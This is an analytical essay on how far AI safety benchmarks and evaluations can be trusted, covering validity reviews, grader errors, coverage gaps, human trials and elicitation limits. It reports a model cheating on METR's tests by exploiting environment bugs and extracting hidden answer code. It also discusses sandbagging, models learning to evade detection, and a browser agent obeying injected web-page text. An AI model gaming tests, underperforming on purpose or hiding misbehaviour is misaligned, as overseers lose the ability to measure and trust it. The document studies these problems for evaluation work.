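The comparison with cars works best for harms common enough to count, such as bad medical advice. For engineered pandemics, evaluators need some other reason to trust the test.

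### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how often benchmarks have weaknesses in validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword. A language model cut the list to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded what each paper set out to measure, how its authors chose and scored the items, and what evidence they gave that the benchmark was valid.

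About 78 percent of the papers defined the property they tested, but only about 41 percent of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition, and the other definitions were contested. About 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the test measures the property it claims to measure. Just 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether one model scored higher than another because it is better or by chance.

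Designers also often used whatever data was easy to get. About 12 percent of the benchmarks used only such data, and another 27 percent used some. This can bias the results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to test designers. Designers should define the property, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative items and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also check whether models saw the questions in training, report statistical uncertainty, analyze the errors models make and justify the claim that the test measures the property. Bean and colleagues applied this list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They judged the benchmark generally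 valid for school mathematics but were more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

The review's findings apply more to academic benchmarks than to the private tests a licensed verifier might use, because it excluded tests that companies publish without peer review. Only about 8 percent of the benchmarks it covered concerned alignment. Two reviewers who read the same paper also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

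*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79 percent relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their severity grades.

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues give figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, which refused 95 percent of test requests for hateful or toxic content and 85 percent of those for sexual content. In a large set of real conversations, these categories made up about 0.14 and 5.9 percent of queries. Multiplying the rate of non-refusal by the share of queries gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print about 120 for sexual content, which does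 not follow from their own formula.)

### Safety scores that track ability

A test named after a safety property may mostly measure how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Safetywashing* by combining 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and models' scores on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that both scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

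Among chat models, general capability had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. Students' math scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, also have a correlation of about 0.82. A company could therefore raise these safety scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

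TruthfulQA also shows that a score may not measure what the test's name suggests. A model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. A more knowledgeable model will usually repeat fewer misconceptions, but it could still lie about things it knows. To test honesty directly, evaluators need an independent way to find out what the model believes.

Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), by contrast, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67. A high correlation with capability does not prove that a safety test is invalid, since greater ability can reduce some risks, such as accidents caused by incompetence. But it is a mistake to count the same improvement twice, once as ability and again as safety.

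Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight because of problems with the scores. They found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behavior the correlation with ability was negative, meaning that more capable models scored worse. The findings held when they analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

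The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for bias, may also reflect how well a model reasons. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John," but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

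Weak agreement between safety benchmarks could mean that some are bad, or that "bias" covers several unrelated things. Desai and colleagues don't claim to know which. Either way, a buyer who reads that a model "passed a bias test" needs to know which test.

### Graders that make mistakes

Developers often use another language model to grade free-text answers. A grader can be right most of the time and still be nearly useless for finding rare failures. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people labeled 146 of 5,000 decisions about model responses as harmful. The automated grader made 329 errors, for an accuracy of 93 percent. A grader that called everything harmless would have made only 146 errors, for an accuracy of 97 percent.

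This grader caught only 48 percent of the harmful cases, and 77 percent of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Missing that many harmful cases would roughly double the upper bound on the failure rate after a run of tests with no recorded failures. The misses also followed a pattern, since 63 of the 76 harmful responses it missed had an educational or explanatory framing. An attacker who asks for a lesson on a dangerous subject might therefore get past both the model and the grader.

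In other settings, graders tend to overestimate the danger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with human judgments of 6,442 responses from tests in which attackers try to get past a model's safeguards. On average the graders did only slightly better than chance, and they significantly overestimated how often attacks succeeded. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language-model graders recognize refusals well but overrate the harm in empty compliance, such as a response that promises step-by-step instructions but gives none.

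Graders' errors also vary with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that automated graders were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The language and style of an answer could change the verdict, and different graders often disagreed about the same answer. An auditor who uses an automated grader therefore has to check it against human experts on the kind of answer being graded.

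### How wording and format change the score

Small choices in how testers ask a question can affect the results as much as the question itself. Desai and colleagues compared some of their results with HELM's, which came from prompts that included worked examples. The average rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.25 on four benchmarks that require free-text answers to match a key exactly, and 0.74 on the other ten. These figures are rough, since the comparison covers only three models and Desai and colleagues singled out the four benchmarks because the rankings disagreed.

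Problems with answer format help explain the disagreement. On one benchmark, a model produced no answer that the scoring program could read. Another benchmark's instructions were to answer with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52 of those questions.

A test's format can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs that used a language model as grader tended to rank models more similarly than pairs that tested the same concept.

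### Where a valid measure exists

Much of this criticism concerns vague concepts and graded text, but many questions about AI agents involve neither, such as whether an agent deleted a file or whether an exploit ran. A program can answer these by inspecting the computer afterwards, so a valid measure of this kind of damage already exists. The test's name still has to match what it checks. A test that checks only for deletion shouldn't be called a test of trustworthiness, because an agent that deletes nothing might have sent a copy of the file to a stranger.

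Researchers can also improve poor measures. Because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on a refusal test, they built separate tests of over-refusal, with harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly reject. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored well on one kind of test tended to score badly on the other, which shows that the over-refusal tests measure something distinct. Ren and colleagues give another example, from tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20.

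Testers can usefully measure whether a model refuses openly harmful requests if they report each kind of request separately, count refusals of harmless requests and check the grader. Help with biological weapons is harder to measure, because question sets show only indirectly how much a model would help someone. Trials with volunteers measure this more directly. For bias, testers can compare how a system treats different groups in one decision, such as a loan application, but no single score measures bias in general. There is still no generally accepted measure of honesty, the spread of misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots.

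A bias audit may leave out kinds of discrimination that are hard to measure. New York City requires automated hiring tools to be audited for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Advocates who asked why the law left out disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). A hiring tool can therefore pass the required audit without anyone checking how it treats disabled applicants.

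## Which users, languages and tasks the tests cover

Every test leaves out some people. New York's bias audits, for example, leave out one group of job applicants. Even if a test measures exactly what it is meant to measure, the result applies directly only to the people, tasks and conditions it included. A test's external validity is the degree to which its result also holds beyond them.

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines a system's context as a combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and surroundings. For a language model, six dimensions of that context make an obvious difference:

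- **User:** a nurse, a lonely teenager or someone looking for a way around the safeguards.
- **Task:** summarizing a contract, diagnosing a rash, booking a flight.
- **Language:** including dialects and messages that mix languages.
- **Length:** a single question, or a conversation that goes on for weeks.
- **Tools and permissions:** whether the model can only write text or can also send email, run programs and spend money.
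- **Sector:** a wrong answer usually does more harm in a hospital than in a shop.

### How quickly the settings multiply

Suppose an auditor distinguishes 5 kinds of user, 20 tasks, 10 languages, 3 lengths, 8 sets of tools and 10 sectors. That makes 240,000 settings. To bound the failure rate in each at 1 percent, the auditor would need about 300 tests without a failure per setting, or 72 million in all. Eight sets of tools is a low number. If a customer can switch ten tools on or off separately, there are 1,024 sets, and the number of settings rises to about 31 million.

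Many of these combinations rarely occur, and software engineers use pairwise testing to avoid testing the rest one by one. They choose settings so that every pair of features appears together at least once. With 20 tasks and 10 languages, this takes at least 200 settings, and a good design needs few more. At 300 tests per setting, the total falls from 72 million to about 60,000.

Testing features in pairs works if failures come from one feature or from two in combination, such as a particular language with a particular tool. The tests could still miss a failure that occurs only in long conversations, in Swahili, with access to email. An auditor who tests pairs therefore assumes that most failures involve no more than two features, and needs some evidence for this.

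### What developers and outsiders report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and whether a model works equally well for different groups. A score of 0 meant no mention of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result.

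Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders scored 2.64. The gap is partly due to how the researchers searched. Developers with nothing to report scored zero, but the researchers would rarely have found such outsiders, because they looked for outside work subject by subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers.

Still, the developers' scores are low in absolute terms. Google's reports averaged 1.33, OpenAI's 1.18 and Anthropic's 0.67 on differences in performance between groups, the subject closest to which users a test covers. A developer that mentioned the subject in every report but never gave a result would average 1.

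Reuel and colleagues also found that developers were reporting less about bias and environmental costs than they used to. In interviews, one developer said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

The survey records whether developers reported a test, not whether the test was good, and it leaves out biosecurity and similar dangers. It also covers models but not the products built on them. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluating a product requires knowledge of its setting, which the model's developer often lacks.

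In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used AI agents for eight kinds of safety information, such as protective measures, test results and outside testing. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (eight per agent). For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and only three agents had documented testing by a third party.

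Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, a buyer can at best read about the underlying model. But an agent's tools can create dangers that would not appear in a test of the model without them. For example, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, a flaw that testers can find only by letting the agent read a web page.

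Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to the browser agent Comet, although browser agents are among those that act with the least supervision. Across the index, 60 percent of the safety entries for browser agents were empty, compared with 66 percent for agents that automate business processes and 44 percent for chat products. Developers may well have run tests they didn't publish. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

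### Testing in other languages

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, one of which measured knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said that this first exercise was meant more to teach the institutes how to run a joint test than to produce new results.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise in February 2025. It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. In its summary of the results, Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, notes that grading is subjective, translations are imperfect and automated evaluation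 has limits.

Results from translated tests are hard to interpret. If a model gives harmful answers more often in Telugu than in English, it may be less safe in Telugu, but the translator may instead have made a suspicious request sound innocent, or the automated grader may misgrade Telugu answers. A translated test also contains requests that English speakers make, which may differ from those Telugu speakers make.

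There is still reason to think that safety training can work less well outside English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports this weakness, especially in languages with little training text and in prompts that mix languages, and cites joint testing led by Singapore's institute as an example. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum is an industry body whose members sell these models, so it has little motive to exaggerate the problem. Mixed-language prompts also give testers more to cover, since ten languages form 45 pairs, even before counting dialects or words spelled out in another alphabet.

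In July 2025 the institutes published a third exercise, on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Participants came from nine governments and government bodies. Their goal was again to work out common methods, so the governments' own testers were not yet ready to certify an agent for worldwide use.

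### A medical trial with the public

Most benchmarks leave out the user altogether, because testers put a complete question to the model and grade its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference the user makes. Their study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in Nature Medicine in February 2026. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

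Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. All three agreed on the best course of action in each scenario, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups, each similar in makeup to the national population. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could ask it unlimited questions. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants each received one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

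When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants using the models, which works out to somewhat under half of cases. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

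The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, well below 95 percent, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began with only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. Users also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions that users finally named, 39 percent were correct, which is little better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

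The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper kinds of test, and neither predicted these problems well. They first gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics. The exam score was higher than the score with real users in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and the two scores were largely uncorrelated. They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly correlated with those of real people, which weakens the case for using simulation to cover many kinds of user.

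Participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have, and a frightened patient might take more care. Developers have also replaced all three models, and a newer model may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Testing that would require repeating the trial with people, because the old models already had high exam scores.

### A laboratory trial with novices

For biological weapons, evaluators worry that a model will help people too much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial. At the time, leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to fix failed experiments. The trial tested whether that ability would help beginners do the physical work.

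The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

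Participants got goals but no instructions. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in.

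Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 because only nine participants succeeded. Access to the models could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

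Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Of the participants with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

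Transcripts help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

In both trials, the scores the models earned on their own overstated what people achieved with their help. Someone who relied on those scores would have been too confident that a medical chatbot was safe and too worried about beginners making viruses.

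The laboratory result also has limited external validity, because the study tested beginners over eight weeks with models from mid-2025. It doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, who might recognize a wrong sequence and ask again. More capable models have come out since. Hong and colleagues recommend further physical trials as models and their users improve.

### Testing applications where people use them

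Few evaluators can run trials like these for every product. Two government-backed programs have tried to make routine testing more realistic in some of the same ways.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's ARIA program, to which five organizations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan trips, plan meals or discuss television series without giving away the plot. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a model should withhold.

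NIST tested the applications with a fixed script of prompts, with red teaming, and with field tests, where people used the application for the task as they might at home. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for three of the applications. The published totals are hard to compare across the three kinds of test because they combine different questions. The table below therefore averages NIST's published per-question scores for only the five questions that annotators answered for all three kinds.

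| Application | Fixed script | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Meal planning | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The scripted test made the travel planner look much safer than it was in field testing, and the meal planner much more dangerous. Greenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations for the meal planner result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed in the scripted test, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The gap remains when annotators' scores are used for both tests, which is evidence that the first explanation doesn't fully account for it.

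These numbers are rough. The television script had three prompts and the meals script had eight, and the results rest on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. The scores come without margins of error. They are a reason to distrust short scripts, but they don't show how inaccurate a longer, better script would be. NIST says in its *ARIA Program Overview* that ARIA is not designed for oversight or certification.

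Singapore's program tested products that organizations were already using or about to launch. In early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singapore government agency, matched 17 organizations that deploy AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes applications from ten industries, including banking and health care. Twelve were for internal users and five for external users, and a person stayed involved in the work in twelve of the 17. The ground rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

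The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check applications open to the public for offensive or harmful content. They mostly had to build test sets for the particular use, because nobody had suitable data ready. Even deciding which risks to test took considerable effort. They also found that checking intermediate steps could help, since the final output alone may not show where an application went wrong.

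The pilot shows that outside firms can test live products in their own settings, but testing 17 products took more than 100 people and hundreds of hours. Its organizers wanted to establish good practice and help a testing market develop, not to measure whether the tests predicted failures after launch. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that some participants also asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. Until such standards exist, whether a system is certified may depend on which firm the customer hires.

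### Certifying only named uses

One way to address the coverage problem is to certify a model only for the uses that were tested. Drug regulators similarly approve a medicine for particular conditions. A verifier could certify a chatbot to answer billing questions from a bank's customers in English and Malay, provided it can't move money. If the tester drew questions from the bank's records, the sample would resemble real use, and the rule of three would give a meaningful bound on the failure rate.

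This is the sounder answer for most commercial products, and official guidance is moving toward it. In August 2026, NIST was seeking comments on a framework to help organizations design tests around their own systems' risks and goals, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026).

But many AI products aren't built for one particular use. A general chatbot's selling point is that people can ask it anything, and customers use agent-building platforms in ways the provider never sees. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which those agents will be used, and its customers can't inspect the model. A verifier would have to either certify each customer's agent separately or certify the platform for a short list of uses and leave the rest to the customers.

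People also use systems for purposes other than the certified one. A bank customer may ask the billing assistant whether to stop taking a medicine, and an attacker will ignore the certified use. Certification for a named use therefore has to establish that other uses are safe too, either because the system reliably refuses them or because it lacks the tools to do damage. For harms like weapons development, limiting the certificate to a narrow use gives little protection as long as the public can access the full model.

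If the certificate brings legal protection, lawmakers would have to limit the protection to the same uses.

### Arguing from tested settings to untested ones

The other answer is that behavior carries over from one setting to another because the same network produces it in each. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators could concentrate on a handful of models, since nearly all the agents in their index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If good behavior carried over reliably, buyers could learn a great deal about thousands of products from careful tests of those few models.

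Good behavior must carry over to new situations to some extent, or developers couldn't train models to behave well on requests that nobody has written yet. But the evidence so far also includes clear failures. Safety training weakens in some languages, exam scores didn't predict how patients fared, and NIST's script misjudged applications in both directions. An application's own tools and filters can also change the result. An auditor would have to measure how well behavior carries over, for which harms and across which differences.

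To check whether test results carry over to other settings, an auditor can test the model in some settings, forecast how often it will fail in others, and then test those too. The new settings have to differ from the old ones as much as real uses do. If the auditor tests 900 English prompts and forecasts the results on another 100, success shows only that the prompts are alike. Leaving out a whole language, type of tool or industry and forecasting the results there would be more informative.

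Random selection could make this manageable. Suppose the auditor draws 300 settings at random from a list of all 240,000, with more heavily used settings more likely to be drawn. If the model stays within the forecast failure rate in all 300, the rule of three, applied to settings, gives 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of use takes place in settings where the forecast is wrong. The bound depends on how many settings the auditor draws, not how many are on the list, so it would be the same for a list of 31 million. At 300 tests per setting, the audit would take about 90,000 tests.

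This addresses the multiplication of settings but has two weaknesses. First, the auditor can draw only from settings on the list, which leaves out uses nobody has thought of, and even a small untested share of use can dominate the overall bound. Second, the remaining 1 percent may be where the harm is, especially if attackers look for it. For those cases, an auditor would also need an explanation of why the good behavior should carry over, specific enough to predict where it would fail, and would then have to test there.

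Testing many settings is also harder when the harm depends on what people do with the answers. An auditor can run 90,000 short exchanges by machine, but the medical trial needed 600 human responses for each model, and the laboratory trial took eight weeks to test one sequence of tasks on one kind of user. With trials like these, an auditor might manage ten settings. Even if the forecast held in all ten, it could still be wrong for about a quarter of use.

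## Why failing to find a danger does not rule it out

Forecasts about untested settings start from what the model did in tests, which may be less than it could have done. A model that breaks into a practice network once can break into at least that network. But 300 failures could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers explained the task badly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped it too soon. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often the model would succeed if the same testers continued in the same way, but not on what someone with a better method could get it to do.

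Elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to bring out the most a model can do. Methods include better prompts, better tools, more computation and further training.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish the least a model can do but not the most. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. Their argument has four steps:

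1. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much.
2. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do.
3. New tools, further training or new ways of using a model can turn failures into successes.
4. A failure is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

For the third step, they cite a test of whether models can exploit a common type of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the errors. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They add that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in a user's prompt.

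The first three steps seem right to me, but the fourth depends on how good the search was. If testers would find the ability nine times out of ten when it is present, their failure to find it is good evidence that it's absent, but testers rarely know how often their search would succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that the problem is less severe for human misuse, because testers need to find only what an attacker could make a model do, not everything it can do. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Testers are probably better than amateurs at drawing out a model's abilities, but they may not be better than a government's specialists.

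A model that pursues harmful aims of its own may be better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them, so tests may miss some of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart consider this limit fundamental as long as testers judge ability from behavior alone.

### How much results change with effort

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and in files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds when he excluded runs affected by a software bug, and by 14 points when he counted those runs as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6. Part of the larger gap may come from the tools, since the simplest scaffold browsed the web differently.

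Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the data did not show this. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, however, reports that the room for improvement shrinks as the weaker model gets better. The two findings are consistent if the scaffold's effect depends on how close a model already is to the top score. With the bug removed, the scaffold changed Opus's score by 3 points on GAIA's easier level and 28 on the harder one. A better scaffold could therefore matter most on tests for dangerous abilities that the model mostly fails.

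Safety scores may be less sensitive to scaffolds. Starace cites a study by Gringras, with more than 62,000 observations, in which scaffolds had little effect on safety scores when the test format stayed the same.

The amount of computation a model is allowed during a test can also affect its score, though not on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models with far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points to the average score. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose by a similar amount when the budget went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, nearly doubling it added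 0.3 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

A score that has stopped rising shows at most the limit of one method, and some scores are still rising when the test ends. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model had leveled off by 16,000 tokens. But letting models revise their answers, and counting the best one, raised the share of good answers by about 14 points compared with counting the first. An evaluator who only increased the token budget would have missed this gain. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods simple on purpose, so a determined user could probably do better.

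Researchers found that newer models usually get more out of a large budget. If so, a test with a fixed budget will usually understate a newer model's capabilities by more than an older one's.

### Adding a safety margin

A defender of evaluations can reply that testers don't need to know the exact limit of a model's ability. They can try harder than the people they are worried about, add a margin for methods that somebody may invent later, and check whether the total is still below a dangerous level.

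For example, suppose a model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The largest gap Starace found between scaffolds was 28 points, so a cautious tester might assume that the model could reach 68 percent and ask whether that would be acceptable. But GPT-4 Turbo improved by 66 points with a new scaffold, and adding that margin would take the estimate past 100 percent, so the tester would learn nothing about the model's upper limit. The method therefore needs a defensible margin and a test hard enough that the model still scores well below 100 percent.

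When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it estimated the model's 50 percent time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor for two dangers: automating AI research, and copying itself and surviving outside human control. Even the top of the range was under six hours, and METR saw no risky change in how OpenAI had built or trained the model. This evidence seems a reasonable basis for a decision, though it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

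AI companies also use margins for models they have not yet built. They test for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and if the model lacks it, they assume they can safely keep training. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, so a model could gain the dangerous one before the next test. The two abilities could also appear together, which would give no warning.

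### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of a test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that summer (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

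The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years at the same pace. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

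METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a lower bound on a model's ability, because cheating doesn't show that the model can do the work. It doesn't make sense for an upper bound, because a model that cheats may still be able to do the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

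METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Both are sensible evidence, but a trend is a poor guide to whether a model has jumped ahead of it, which is the main possibility an upper bound would rule out.

METR also concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no GPT-5.6 model reaches even the lower "High" threshold. METR's report does not independently confirm that claim.

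METR found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring because the misconduct was fairly overt and OpenAI had itself caught and reported incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean result would then be hard to interpret, since it could come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its bad behavior well.

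### Models that hold back

A test might also miss a danger because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can do this only if it can tell a test from real use or otherwise singles out certain tasks. Further training is the main remedy, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that it may work where people can supply examples of the right answer. It can't work for abilities no human has, because nobody could write the examples.

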